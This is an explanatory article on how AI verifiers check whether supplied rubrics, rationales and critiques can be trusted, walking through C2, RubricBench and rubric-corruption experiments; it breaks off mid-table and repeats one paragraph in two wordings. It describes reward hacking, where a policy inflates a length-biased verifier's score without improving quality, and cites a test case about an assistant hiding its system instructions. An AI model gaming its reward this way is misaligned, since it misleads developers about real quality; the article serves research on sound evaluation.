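# Validity checks by AI verifiers: deciding whether a supplied rubric, rationale or critique can be trusted

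## What AI judges are given, and what a validity check does

A verifier, or judge, is an AI model that scores an answer or picks the better of two. Developers rely on verifiers because people cannot grade everything that language models write, and older automatic measures do badly on open-ended tasks. Most of those measures compared an answer's wording with that of a reference answer. Wolfe explains in the newsletter article *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* that these measures tend to agree poorly with human preferences, since one question can have many good answers in different words.

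Developers often give a verifier more than the question and the answers. They may also supply a list of criteria, an argument for one of the answers, a criticism of an answer, or an answer to treat as correct. Any of this supplied material can be wrong. A validity check is the step in which the verifier, or a second model, decides whether the material can be trusted before the verifier uses it to reach a verdict.

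Suppose a user pastes in a news article about a town council's vote to close a swimming pool and asks for a two-sentence summary. Answer A has two sentences and answer B has nine, all of them accurate. The correct verdict is A, because B ignores the user's limit. Researchers call the verdict that counts as correct the gold label, and it usually comes from a human who compared the answers. But the verifier has also received a set of criteria that rewards length, and it picks B.

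### How a verdict trains a model

A wrong verdict on one summary does little harm, but verdicts matter more when they are used to train another model. In reinforcement learning, a model called the policy produces outputs, each output gets a number called the reward, and training shifts the policy toward outputs with higher rewards. An ordinary program can compute the reward for a sum or for code that comes with tests. No such program exists for summaries or medical advice, so a verifier's score is used as the reward, and the verifier is then called a reward model.

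Given a list of criteria, the verifier can mark each criterion *k* as met (*c*ₖ = 1) or not (*c*ₖ = 0). The reward is then Σ*w*ₖ*c*ₖ / Σ*w*ₖ, where *w*ₖ is the criterion's weight. Developers can also show the verifier all the criteria at once and ask for one overall score. Either method turns a fuzzy preference into a single number, as *Judging the Judges* (2026) puts it.

Two training methods come up repeatedly in this field. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning, the policy writes several outputs for the same request, and each output's reward is compared with the group's average. Outputs that score above the average become more likely, and those that score below it become less likely. If the policy writes eight summaries of the swimming-pool article and the verifier gives the long ones 0.9 and the short ones 0.3, the policy learns to write long summaries.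 Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) instead trains on pairs of existing outputs, one preferred and one rejected, and makes the preferred output more probable relative to the rejected one. A verifier can supply these pairs by choosing between candidate answers. If it chose B, the resulting pair would train the policy to ignore the user's limit.

A policy that raises its score this way, without improving the quality the score is meant to measure, is reward hacking. Researchers also use GRPO and DPO to train verifiers and the models that write the verifiers' criteria.

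### Why verifiers get help, and how the help goes wrong

Verifiers working unaided tend to favour longer answers and struggle with questions they could not answer themselves. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,147 pairs of answers chosen to expose such weaknesses. In many of them, the worse answer is longer, better formatted or more confident in tone. Seven language models that judged these pairs without help agreed with the human preference between 38.8% and 57.3% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. With criteria written by human experts, the same models reached 73.4% to 85.3%. Developers supply such material because, when it is good, it can greatly improve a verifier's judgments, at least on hard pairs.

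The material comes in four main kinds, and each can go wrong in the summary case.

A rubric is a list of criteria, often yes/no questions. The two criteria in the rubric supplied here are whether the summary covers every point in the article and whether it gives enough background for a newcomer. Both would suit a long briefing. Summary B meets them and summary A does not.

A rationale gives reasons in support of an answer. The one attached to B might be that the vote makes no sense without the pool's history, so a faithful summary needs nine sentences. The premise may well be true, but B still doesn't follow the user's request for two sentences.

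A critique points out faults in an answer. The criticism that answer A leaves out the repair costs would be accurate, but it would count an unavoidable omission as a defect. A claim that A misreports the vote would be false, because the article matches A's account.

A reference answer is an answer that the verifier is given as correct and compares the response with. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes verifiers that see only the request, a reference answer and the final step of a response, and return either a yes/no reward or a graded one. If the reference is wrong, such a verifier has little other information to judge the response by. In the summary case, the reference might be a nine-sentence summary written for a different request, and B would resemble it far more closely than A does.

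Material is helpful if it moves the verifier toward the correct verdict and misleading if it moves the verifier away from it. Material can mislead without containing a false sentence, as the rubric shows, and without anyone intending it to. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) notes that many methods generate rubrics by showing a model some preferred and rejected responses and having it propose criteria that separate them, and that these criteria may not carry over to responses the model has not seen. If the preferred responses in the sample happened to be longer, the model could easily propose a criterion that rewards length.

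### The steps of a check, and where it sits

The verifier receives a rubric, rationale or critique along with the request and the answers. It compares this material with what the request calls for, then uses all of it, uses part of it, or rejects it. Using part of it might mean keeping a criterion about accuracy and dropping one about length. If the verifier rejects the material, it turns to a fallback, which usually means judging the answers again without it.

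In *C2*, Kawabata and Sugawara (2026) instruct their verifier to perform a "Rubric Validity Check". The model has to work out the user's core intent, form an idea of the ideal answer, and compare the rubric with both. If the rubric is misleading, the instructions tell the model to discard only the flawed parts and define better criteria. The surrounding system is stricter, because when the verifier labels a rubric misleading, the system discards the accompanying verdict and runs the verifier again without a rubric.

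A fallback can be no better than the verifier's unaided judgement. In the summary case, a verifier that rejects the length-rewarding rubric but is itself biased toward long answers will still pick B.

Developers can put the check in any of three places. C2 includes it in the verdict, where one model writes an analysis, labels the rubric and then chooses an answer. A separate reviewer can also check the material first, so that the judge sees only what has passed. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) do something close to this in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, with a method that makes generated criteria informative, comprehensive and free of overlap before any judge applies them. Finally, a second model, called a meta-verifier, can review whether the verifier's critique is accurate and supports its score. The best-known example is DeepSeekMath-V2, a mathematics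 system from November 2025.

*EnGRICH* (2026) uses a related method for comparisons between two answers. One model reads the task and both answers and lists one to five decisive points that a reader can check against the text. The system then checks the judge's critique against that list. The model that writes the list is not given the critique, the gold label or any human comments, so it cannot tailor the points to them. Once a later verdict or training run relies on the critique, the critique is supplied material, just as a rubric is.

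Where a flawed claim appears may affect whether a model discounts it. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) showed six models a claim with an impossible statistic, a margin of error far too narrow for a sample of 2,400. When the models reviewed the claim alone, each named the specific flaw at least 95% of the time. They then put similar claims into a message thread where four sources disagreed, and asked the models for their own estimate. Across three subject areas, impossible statistics added about 74% as much influence to a source as valid ones did. Telling the models to check the numbers did not fix this, because every model that then trusted the impossible statistics less also trusted the valid ones less.

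This appears to favour a separate reviewer over a check made in the same pass as the verdict, but I would not rely heavily on it.

This seems to favour a separate reviewer over a check made in the same pass as the verdict. But the models mostly missed a subtler statistical flaw even when they reviewed the claim alone. In that setting they also criticised every valid claim, so such a reviewer would reject much sound material. Combining colleagues' estimates is also a different task from applying a rubric.

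### Bad material and bad application

A verifier can misuse a good rubric. Suppose the rubric in the summary case has the right criterion, that the summary must have exactly two sentences. The verifier may note that B fails this criterion and still pick B because B is more informative. A validity check would not prevent this error, because it would correctly accept the rubric.

Kawabata and Sugawara give a clear example. The task was to write a function that returns a list of a fixed length. One program looped forever, the other stopped where it should, and the rubric correctly directed attention to the loop. The verifier correctly labelled the rubric helpful, but then confused the two programs and chose the one that looped forever.

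The *RubricBench* experiment gives a rough idea of the size of each fault. When the models judged with rubrics they had written themselves, their accuracy was 22 to 28 points lower than with the human rubrics. Zhang and colleagues changed only the source of the rubric, so that gap reflects bad material. Even with the human rubrics, accuracy reached only about 85%. The missing 15 points are due partly to real ambiguity about which answer is better and partly to bad application. One judge noted that an answer lacked the complete replacement code the rubric required, but preferred it anyway for its explanation. Bad application can't always be clearly separated from bad material. Zhang and colleagues also list as misapplication a case where both answers met every criterion and the judge broke the tie with a consideration of its own, which could equally be classed as a fault in the rubric.

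Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, come closer to measuring bad application by itself. They took rubrics that humans had vetted, removed the roughly 6% that were ambiguous or impossible to verify, and had models decide whether an output met a single criterion. In one example, an assistant refused to reveal a secret key but cited the hidden instruction that forbade it. The criterion was whether the assistant avoided quoting or paraphrasing its hidden instructions. The judge wrongly answered yes, reasoning that no secret had been revealed.

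Their measure, balanced accuracy, is the average of two shares: the met criteria that a judge correctly identifies as met, and the unmet criteria it correctly identifies as unmet. On research reports, the best model, Gemini-3.1 Pro Preview, scored 94.7, against 94.5 for the human annotators. On the long work records of coding agents, GPT-5.4 scored highest, at 89.4, against 90.5 for the annotators. The best judge for each kind of output applies a clear criterion about as well as people do, though each fell three or four points short of the annotators on the other kind. Smaller judges fall further behind. Qwen3.5-9B, an open model of the size that researchers often train as a verifier, scored 88.1 on research reports and 71.6 on work records. Small error rates also add up over a whole rubric. A judge that is right on 95% of criteria would mark every item in a five-item rubric correctly only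 about 77% of the time, if its errors were independent.

A faulty rubric and a verifier's misuse of a sound one need different remedies, but they are easy to confuse because the usual definition of "misleading" depends on the rubric's effect on the verdict. Under that definition, a sound rubric that the verifier misapplied can be labeled misleading, and a verifier trained on such labels may learn to reject good criteria.

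### The source of the idea in theories of communication

Kawabata and Sugawara drew on work about how people communicate. In *Logic and Conversation*, Grice (1975) argued that talk is normally cooperative, and that each speaker is expected to contribute what the shared purpose requires at that stage. Contributions should be informative enough, true, relevant and clear. Grice compared this with practical help. Someone who needs four screws to mend a car expects to be handed four, and someone who needs sugar for a cake does not expect salt. A speaker who quietly breaks one of these expectations is liable to mislead, because the listener still assumes cooperation. The length-rewarding rubric misleads in much the same way. It looks like help with this request, and a verifier that treats it as help judges wrongly.

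In *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010), Sperber, Clément and colleagues use the title phrase for the capacities that protect people against misinformation from others, including the capacity to judge whom and what to believe. They argue that vigilance is the opposite of blind trust but is compatible with trust and even supports it, much as people can walk calmly through a crowd because everyone watches where the others are going. Vigilance depends on the distinction between understanding a message and accepting it. Likewise, a verifier has to understand a rubric before assessing it, and can understand it without obeying it.

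A listener can be vigilant about the source of a message (is this person competent and honest?) or its content (does this fit with what I already know?). A verifier in C2 has no record of the rubric writer's past reliability, so it checks almost nothing but the content. Sperber and colleagues also describe what a listener can do when a message contradicts a belief. If the source seems unreliable, the listener can dismiss the message. If the source has authority and the belief is weak, the listener can correct the belief. A listener who is confident in both the source and the belief has to give up one of them. Rejecting a rubric and judging without it is like dismissing the message, and following a rubric against one's first impression is like correcting the belief.

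The analogy is weaker on motives. Sperber and colleagues think vigilance may be indispensable mainly because speakers have their own interests and may deceive, whereas a poor rubric from a model is usually just a mistake. They are more guarded about honest mistakes, and write that whether vigilance toward another's competence is worthwhile depends on how much effort it takes and how reliable it is.

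## How misleading criteria change verdicts, and when rejecting them pays

A validity check takes effort and will sometimes reject helpful material. For rubrics, whether the check is worthwhile depends on how much a bad rubric lowers the verifier's accuracy and how much a good one raises it. Kawabata and Sugawara measured both effects before building their check.

### How far a typical rubric moves the verifier

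Kawabata and Sugawara used the hard subset of RM-Bench, a collection of answer pairs for testing verifiers. In this subset the worse answer has the more attractive style, so a verifier that judges by style does badly. Two open models with about eight billion parameters each, Tulu3-8B-SFT and Qwen3-8B, wrote the rubrics without any special training. Each rubric had a short analysis of the request and a checklist of yes/no questions. For the verifiers, Kawabata and Sugawara used GRPO to train copies of the same two models on 5,000 preference pairs to reason about two answers and pick the better one.

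In their first experiment they drew one rubric for each example and ran the verifier with it and without it. They measured the rubric's effect as the change in the probability that the verifier gives to the correct answer:

Δ = *p*(*l* | *c*, *r*) − *p*(*l* | *c*)

Here *c* is the request together with its two answers, *r* is the rubric and *l* is the gold label. Suppose the verifier compares the two summaries of the swimming-pool article and gives the short one a probability of 0.60 without a rubric and 0.35 with the rubric that rewards length. Then Δ is −0.25 and the verdict switches to the wrong summary.

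For both models, most values of Δ were close to zero. Tulu3's larger shifts were harmful much more often than helpful. Qwen3's were more evenly balanced, but helpful rubrics were still rare. A model that trusts every rubric it writes therefore gains little. Across four benchmarks, self-written rubrics lowered the Tulu3 verifier's average accuracy from 55.0% to 52.8% and raised the Qwen3 verifier's from 74.7% to 75.6%.

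Δ measures confidence, though, which can change without changing the verdict. A drop from 0.52 to 0.48 reverses the verdict, but a much larger drop from 0.95 to 0.70 does not. A small Δ is also ambiguous, because the verifier may ignore the rubrics, or it may use them but they add little useful information.

### Good rubrics against bad ones

To separate these explanations, Kawabata and Sugawara sampled five rubrics for each example and had GPT-5 score every rubric from 1 to 5. They counted scores of 4 or 5 as high quality and 1 or 2 as low quality. They then kept 300 examples that had at least one rubric of each kind, so the good and bad rubrics applied to the same cases and a difference in difficulty could not explain the result.

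| Verifier | No rubric | Random rubric | Good rubric | Bad rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 61.0% | 62.4% | 74.7% | 49.3% |
| Tulu3-8B | 50.3% | 48.3% | 58.5% | 39.6% |

The verifiers respond to rubrics. With a bad rubric, Qwen3's accuracy drops to the level of guessing. Tulu3 is no better than guessing to begin with, and a bad rubric makes it pick the worse answer about six times in ten.

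One request in the set was for a program that finds the elements common to two arrays "without using any extra data structures". The good rubric had a question about whether the program avoids lists, sets and dictionaries. The bad rubric had one question about whether the program includes a list to hold the results, and another about whether it avoids such a list. No program can satisfy both questions, and a verifier could use them to justify either verdict.

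Two details of the set-up affect how well these results generalize. First, GPT-5 scored the rubrics without seeing the gold label, but it saw both answers and was instructed to reserve the lowest score for rubrics that would lead to incorrect judgments. A strong model can often work out which answer is better, so GPT-5 was probably sorting rubrics partly by the verdict they would produce. Second, the models that wrote the rubrics had also seen both answers, so a rubric could already contain a verdict. For one arithmetic problem, Qwen3 wrote a criterion that gave away the solution by asking whether the answer correctly gives 72 or gives an incorrect value such as 120. Some of the gain of nearly 14 points may come from such hints, and a rubric written from the request alone might help less.

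The low-quality group also mixes two kinds of rubric. GPT-5 was told to give a 1 to rubrics that would mislead and a 2 to rubrics that were only vague or failed to separate the answers. If the rubrics scored 2 did little harm, accuracy with the misleading ones must have been below the group's 49.3% average.

### Using a checklist only where the verifier wavers

A developer could also avoid bad rubrics by using fewer of them. Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025), in *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, tested a rule that doesn't depend on the rubric's content. They ran each verifier ten times on a case without a checklist, and added one only if the ten results disagreed by more than a set amount. For instance, a seven-to-three vote would trigger a checklist under a threshold of three but not four.

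GPT-4o wrote the checklists by six methods, and eight models of various sizes did the judging, which gives 48 combinations. On 885 pairs of answers, selective use made a statistically significant difference in 20 of the 48. For several models, it beat both using no checklist and using one every time. Using no checklist was the worst option for six of the eight models. On a second task, where the models scored single answers from 1 to 5, selective use made no significant difference in any combination. Inconsistent gold labels may partly explain this, since a model can't agree closely with people who disagree among themselves. Human annotators agreed with one another more than 90% of the time on the pairs, but on the scoring task the correlation between the three experts was only 0.35 for the easier requests and 0.52 for the harder ones.

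The rule makes sense given the Qwen3 and Tulu3 results. When a verifier's ten runs split five to five, a good rubric can help a lot and a bad one can do little harm, because the verdict is already close to a coin toss. When all ten runs agree on the right verdict, a rubric can't improve it but could change it to a wrong one. But the runs can also all agree on a wrong verdict, for example because they all prefer the longer answer, and the rule then withholds a checklist that the verifier needs.

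Furuhashi and colleagues also removed checklist items one at a time and recorded whether the score of a small judge, Qwen2.5-7B, moved toward or away from the human score. In checklists that had lowered agreement with humans, about 40% of the items lowered it individually, mostly slightly. The researchers read a sample of these harmful items and judged more than 85% of them consistent and usable, and many matched criteria that humans had written for the same requests.

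Many criteria classed as misleading because of their effect on the verdict look sensible enough that a careful reader would accept them. Furuhashi and colleagues interpret this finding as a sign that the human scores are inconsistent. Judges misapplying the criteria could also explain it, since small judge models often get individual criteria wrong. In either case, a validity check that examines only the criterion would find no fault in it.

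### Reversed rubrics and incomplete ones

When rubrics supply the reward for training, the kind of fault matters at least as much as the number of faulty rubrics. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors in reinforcement learning, Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out that reversed rubrics ruin a policy, while incomplete ones do only moderate damage.

In *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations whose rubrics award points for good behaviour and deduct them for bad. They corrupted every training rubric in the same way, trained a fresh copy of the model, and tested it on 500 held-out conversations.

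| Rubrics used in training | Score after training |
|---|---|
| No training | 23.4 |
| Intact rubrics | 52.0 |
| Contradictory criteria added | 46.8 |
| Vague criteria added | 43.7 |
| Half the criteria removed | 43.2 |
| High-point and low-point criteria swapped | 8.4 |
| Sign of every score reversed | 4.3 |

These results are for ordinary rubric-based training. Zhou and colleagues also have a method of their own, which shows the policy parts of the rubric early in training. It reached 48.1 with half the criteria removed and 8.2 with the signs reversed. (Gupta and Joshi report 2.9 for the reversed case, lower than either figure in the original study.)

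Training with half of each rubric removed still produced about 70% of the gain. Reversing the signs left the model far worse than before training, but its accuracy on MedQA, a multiple-choice medical exam, fell only from 61.8% to 61.2%. The model apparently kept its medical knowledge and learned to write answers that score poorly under a sound rubric.

Since GRPO compares outputs within a group, the order of their scores matters more than the size. With half the criteria missing, better answers still tend to come out ahead. With the signs reversed, they come out behind. Gupta and Joshi describe this with a quantity called *J*. Let ρ⁺ be the share of bad answers that the verifier rewards, and ρ⁻ the share of good answers that it rejects. If the errors are otherwise random, they scale the training signal by

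*J* = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

A verifier that rewards 10% of bad answers and rejects 20% of good ones has a *J* of 0.7, so the policy learns the right thing more slowly than it would with a perfect verifier. If *J* is zero, the policy learns nothing, and if *J* is negative, it learns the opposite of what the developer wanted. In Gupta and Joshi's interpretation, removing criteria lowers *J* but leaves it positive, while reversing them makes it negative.

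*J* can also be estimated for the RM-Bench results. If a verifier choosing between two answers is right with probability *a* and errs equally in both directions, then *J* = 2*a* − 1. For Qwen3 this gives 0.22 without a rubric, 0.49 with a good one and about −0.01 with a bad one. The bad rubric lowers accuracy by 12 points compared with no rubric, which would be enough to remove the training signal on these pairs. For Tulu3 a bad rubric gives −0.21, which would train the policy to prefer the worse answers. These estimates are rough, because a bad rubric's errors are rarely random. For example, a rubric that rewards length will favour long answers every time.

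A check used for training should therefore prioritize catching criteria that favor the worse response, and it can let incomplete rubrics through. Kawabata and Sugawara's instructions to their verifier are stricter, since they count a rubric that misses key constraints as misleading. That strictness is easier to defend for a single verdict. If a rubric omits only the two-sentence limit, its other criteria can't correctly separate the two swimming-pool summaries, however sound they are.

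### When a check pays

The accuracies from the 300 examples make it possible to estimate when a check improves verdicts. Let *b* be the share of rubrics that are misleading. The check rejects a share *h* of the misleading rubrics (its hit rate) and a share *f* of the helpful ones (its false-alarm rate). Write *good*, *bad* and *none* for the verifier's accuracy with a helpful rubric, with a misleading rubric and with no rubric. After a rejection the verifier judges unaided, so its overall accuracy is

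(1 − *b*)[(1 − *f*)·*good* + *f*·*none*] + *b*[*h*·*none* + (1 − *h*)·*bad*]

The first bracket covers helpful rubrics, which the check mostly accepts but sometimes wrongly rejects. The second covers misleading rubrics, which it mostly rejects but sometimes accepts. A verifier that trusts every rubric has *h* = *f* = 0, so its accuracy is (1 − *b*)·*good* + *b*·*bad*. A verifier that ignores every rubric has accuracy *none*.

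Suppose the check catches 80% of misleading rubrics and wrongly rejects 20% of helpful ones. These rates are illustrative, not experimental. With Qwen3's figures, accuracy would be about 72.0% on cases with a helpful rubric (0.8 × 74.7 + 0.2 × 61.0) and about 58.7% on cases with a misleading one (0.8 × 61.0 + 0.2 × 49.3). If half the rubrics were misleading, overall accuracy would average 65.3%.

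| Share misleading (*b*) | Trust every rubric | Ignore every rubric | Check with *h* = 0.8, *f* = 0.2 | Perfect check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 72.2% | 61.0% | 70.6% | 73.3% |
| 0.3 | 67.1% | 61.0% | 68.0% | 70.6% |
| 0.5 | 62.0% | 61.0% | 65.3% | 67.9% |
| 0.7 | 56.9% | 61.0% | 62.7% | 65.1% |
| 0.9 | 51.8% | 61.0% | 60.0% | 62.4% |

At *b* = 0.1, the check does worse than trusting every rubric, even though it judges 80% of rubrics correctly. Out of 1,000 rubrics, 900 are helpful, and the check rejects 180 of these, which loses about 25 correct verdicts. It also rejects 80 of the 100 misleading rubrics, which gains about 9. About 70% of the rubrics it rejects are helpful.

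The break-even points follow from two differences. Let *G* = *good* − *none* be what a helpful rubric adds, which is 13.7 points for Qwen3, and let *L* = *none* − *bad* be what a misleading one takes away, which is 11.7. The check beats trusting everything when

*b* · *h* · *L* > (1 − *b*) · *f* · *G*

that is, when the harm it prevents exceeds the help it throws away. It beats ignoring everything when

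(1 − *b*)(1 − *f*) · *G* > *b*(1 − *h*) · *L*

so that the help it lets in exceeds the harm it lets in. With these numbers, the check beats trusting everything when *b* is above about 0.23, and it beats ignoring everything when *b* is below about 0.82. Its lead over the better of the two alternatives is largest near *b* = 0.54, where it comes to almost 4 points. For Tulu3, which loses more from a bad rubric than it gains from a good one, the same check pays between about 0.16 and 0.75.

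Such a range exists whenever the hit rate is higher than the false-alarm rate. If the two are equal, the check rejects at random and never beats both alternatives. The range's position depends on how strict the check is. For Qwen3, a lenient check that catches half the misleading rubrics and wrongly rejects 5% of the helpful ones would beat both alternatives from about *b* = 0.10 to 0.69. A strict check that catches 95% but wrongly rejects half of the helpful ones would do so from about 0.38 to 0.92. The lenient check is therefore the better choice for a developer whose rubrics are mostly good.

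The last column of the table shows the limit of validity checks. On cases with a bad rubric, even a perfect check can't make the verifier do better than it would unaided, so the gain over ignoring rubrics can't exceed (1 − *b*)·*G*. When nine rubrics in ten are bad, a perfect check adds only 1.4 points to unaided judgement, and the effort is better spent on writing better rubrics.

The share of bad rubrics in practice is harder to estimate. If every rubric in the 300 examples were either good or bad, the accuracy with random rubrics would imply a *b* of about 0.48 for Qwen3 and 0.54 for Tulu3, well inside the range where the check helps overall. But the random draws also included middling rubrics, and Kawabata and Sugawara had picked these examples because they had both good and bad rubrics. Human-written rubrics are presumably misleading far less often, so a check with a 20% false-alarm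 rate could easily do more harm than good on them.

### Where the estimate could go wrong

The formula's most important assumption is that whether the check rejects a rubric does not depend on how hard the case is. This is probably false, because a verifier needs the same understanding of a case to label the rubric as to choose between the answers. A verifier that doesn't understand a case will tend to misjudge the rubric too, and a rubric has the most influence in these cases.

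To show the size of the effect, suppose half the cases are easy and half are hard, with the invented accuracies and rejection rates below.

| | No rubric | Good rubric | Bad rubric | Bad rubrics rejected | Good rubrics rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy cases | 80% | 84% | 78% | 100% | 0% |
| Hard cases | 42% | 65.4% | 20.6% | 60% | 40% |

Every column still averages to the figure used before (61.0%, 74.7% and 49.3% for accuracy, 0.8 for hits and 0.2 for false alarms). But at *b* = 0.5 the check now gives 63.4% accuracy instead of 65.3%, and its lead over trusting every rubric shrinks from 3.3 points to 1.4. The range of *b* in which it beats both alternatives narrows to between about 0.39 and 0.68. The check can also do better than the formula predicts, if the rubrics it misses are mainly vague ones that would not have changed the verdict. A developer can't tell which is happening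 from the average hit and false-alarm rates, and would need to measure accuracy separately on the cases the check accepts and the cases it rejects.

The formula also treats every rubric as either helpful or misleading, whereas most of the rubrics in the first experiment had almost no effect. This matters less, because a rubric with no effect yields the same accuracy whether the check accepts it or not. Adding such rubrics shrinks every gain and loss by the same proportion and leaves the break-even points unchanged, provided that *b* counts only the rubrics with an effect. For Qwen3 and the illustrative check, breaking even requires at least 3 misleading rubrics for every 10 helpful ones.

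A further assumption is that checking a rubric doesn't change how the verifier judges. Training a model to check rubrics might improve its verdicts on accepted rubrics or damage its unaided judgement, and then *good*, *bad* and *none* would all need measuring again. The only available data for testing the formula come from a verifier that does no checking. When Kawabata and Sugawara mixed good and bad rubrics, Qwen3's accuracy fell from about 73% with 10% of them bad to 52% with 90% bad. The formula gives 72.2% and 51.8%, but a close match is expected because they used the same 300 examples.

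The formula also leaves out computation. Under the illustrative rates, the check sends half of all cases back for a second verdict when *b* is 0.5, and about a quarter when *b* is 0.1. Generating the rubric takes computation too, whether or not the verifier uses it. With both included, Kawabata and Sugawara's full system took 4.8 seconds per example with Qwen3 on a single graphics processor, compared with 2.0 seconds for a verifier that never sees a rubric. If the rubric already exists, such as one written by an expert, the only extra computation is for the check and any second verdicts.

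## Training a verifier to accept or reject a rubric

A preference dataset records which of two answers people preferred, but it contains no rubrics and no labels showing which rubrics to trust. Kawabata and Sugawara created these labels by measuring how each rubric affected a verdict. Their system, C2 ("Cooperative yet Critical"), uses the labels to train a generator that writes rubrics and a verifier that can reject them. Both start as copies of the same base model, either Tulu3-8B-SFT or Qwen3-8B.

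### Labelling rubrics by their effect

The labelling starts from 5,000 preference pairs. For each pair, the untrained base model judges the two answers without a rubric, and the system records the judge margin:

*m*₀ = log *p*(*l* | *c*) − log *p*(*l̄* | *c*)

Here *c* and the gold label *l* are as before, and *l̄* is the other label. A positive margin means that the model leans toward the correct answer. The base model then writes 16 different rubrics for the pair and judges again with each one, which gives a margin *m*(*r*) for every rubric *r*. Two rules turn the margins into labels:

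- *r* is helpful if *m*(*r*) > max(0, *m*₀)
- *r* is misleading if *m*(*r*) < min(0, *m*₀)

Suppose the model's margin on the swimming-pool summaries starts at 0.4, which gives the short summary a probability of about 0.60. A rubric that checks whether the summary has two sentences raises the margin to 1.1 (a probability of 0.75), so it is helpful. A rubric that rewards length lowers the margin to −0.5 (0.38), which is below zero, so it is misleading. A rubric about spelling lowers the margin to 0.2 (0.55). It gets neither label because it weakens the correct verdict without overturning it.

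If the model starts out wrong, with a margin of −0.4, a rubric is labeled helpful only if it raises the margin above zero, and misleading only if it lowers the margin below −0.4. A rubric that raises the margin to −0.2 is an improvement but leaves the verdict wrong, so it also gets no label.

From each pair's rubrics, the system keeps only the helpful one with the highest margin and the misleading one with the lowest. If either kind is missing, the base model writes up to five more batches, and the system drops the pair if one is still missing. This removed only 97 pairs for Tulu3 and 352 for Qwen3. Most rubrics barely move a verdict, but the base model nearly always writes both a helpful rubric and a misleading one within 96 attempts.

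This method needs no human labour beyond the original preferences, but the labels have weaknesses. They record how an untrained eight-billion-parameter model responded to each rubric, so a sound rubric that the model misapplied can be labelled misleading. The selection also removes the rubrics between the extremes, so the verifier trains on the clearest cases, although many of the rubrics it later judges are neither very good nor very bad. Exactly half of the training rubrics are misleading, and the share in use may differ.

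### Training the rubric generator

The generator learns by DPO, with the helpful rubric as the preferred output and the misleading one as the rejected output. It receives the request and both answers, as the base model did when it wrote the training rubrics.

Kawabata and Sugawara had GPT-5 score rubrics for 200 examples from the hard subset of RM-Bench, using the 1-to-5 scale from their preliminary experiments. After training, the mean score rose from 2.11 to 2.66 for Tulu3 and from 3.15 to 3.52 for Qwen3. This closed most of the gap to much larger models from the same families, Tulu3-70B (2.85) and Qwen3-32B (3.62), but the average Tulu3 rubric still scored below the level GPT-5 was told to call acceptable.

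One example is an algebra problem about a cubic equation whose roots are three different positive integers that must add up to 7. The worse of two answers used 1, 2 and 3, which add up to 6. The untrained Tulu3 wrote two general questions, about whether the answer includes all the steps and whether it gives a correct solution. After training, the generator wrote a question about whether the answer finds roots with the required sum, which is where the two answers differ.

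### Training the verifier

GRPO trains the verifier on two kinds of task. In the first, it receives only the request and the answers, and picks the better answer. In the second, it also receives a rubric, which it must label helpful or misleading before picking. The 5,000 pairs without rubrics and the two rubric tasks for each surviving pair add up to 14,806 training examples for Tulu3 and 14,296 for Qwen3.

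On the rubric tasks the reward has three terms, each +1 for success and −1 for failure:

*R* = 0.6·*R*(verdict) + 0.3·*R*(rubric label) + 0.1·*R*(format)

The format term only checks that the output has its parts in the required order. On tasks without a rubric, the middle term disappears. Kawabata and Sugawara chose the weights by trying four settings on 500 held-out examples, and the same setting won for both models. If the format is correct, the possible rewards are:

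| Verdict | Rubric label | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 1.0 |
| Right | Wrong | 0.4 |
| Wrong | Right | −0.2 |
| Wrong | Wrong | −0.8 |

A correct verdict earns twice the reward of a correct label. But GRPO compares each output with the average of its group, so the effect of a reward of 0.4 depends on the other attempts. Say the verifier makes eight attempts at one example. Four get everything right, two get only the verdict right, one gets only the label right, and one gets both wrong. The average reward is 0.475, so training makes the two attempts with a right verdict and a wrong label slightly less likely. In a group where most verdicts were wrong, the same attempts would be well above average, and training would reinforce them, including their wrong labels. Training therefore does more to encourage correct rubric labels on cases the verifier already judges well.

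### Inference and the validity check

In use, the generator writes one rubric for each case. If the verifier labels the rubric misleading, it judges the case without the rubric.

The first prompt instructs the verifier to exercise "vigilance", since the rubric may be incomplete or wrong. Under the heading "Rubric Validity Check", the verifier has to establish what the user wants and what a correct answer must contain, and then decide whether the rubric agrees with both. It then compares the two answers by the criteria it considers valid. It outputs the label, followed by the verdict, only after this reasoning. The prompt defines a misleading rubric partly by its outcome, as one that "would lead to selecting the wrong response if followed strictly". To apply that definition, the verifier must judge which response is wrong.

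In one published transcript, a user asked how to make bubble solution. The generator's rubric had already named the better answer in its analysis and criticised the other for including vinegar. The verifier compared the two answers on every criterion and found the same one better each time before it labelled the rubric reliable. The label was correct, but a verifier could produce such labels just by checking whether the rubric agrees with its own judgement of the answers.

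In another case, the task was to write a function that splits a sentence into words at commas and spaces. The rubric wrongly included a check for whether the function preserves commas inside words. The verifier labelled the rubric misleading and picked the right program. Kawabata and Sugawara present this as a success, but the verifier's reasoning is less convincing. Most of it repeats the rubric's mistake, faulting the worse program for removing commas from words. The verifier then concludes that both programs correctly treat commas as separators, although the worse program would turn "Hi,my" into "Himy". It earned full marks for both its label and its choice without finding the real bug.

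### Accuracy on four benchmarks

Kawabata and Sugawara compared C2 mainly with the kind of verifier they had used in their preliminary experiments, which is trained without rubrics. They also gave that verifier rubrics from its own base model and from Qwen3-32B, which is four times larger. They tested on RM-Bench, RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and JudgeBench. RewardBench covers chat, safety and reasoning, and RewardBench 2 has four answers to each question. JudgeBench tests factual and logical correctness, and a verifier scores only if it picks the correct answer in both orders, so random guessing would give about 25%.

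| | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RewardBench 2 | JudgeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Tulu3-8B-SFT** | | | | | |
| Untrained | 67.2 | 56.1 | 35.2 | 22.7 | 45.3 |
| Trained, no rubric | 73.7 | 64.9 | 45.6 | 35.8 | 55.0 |
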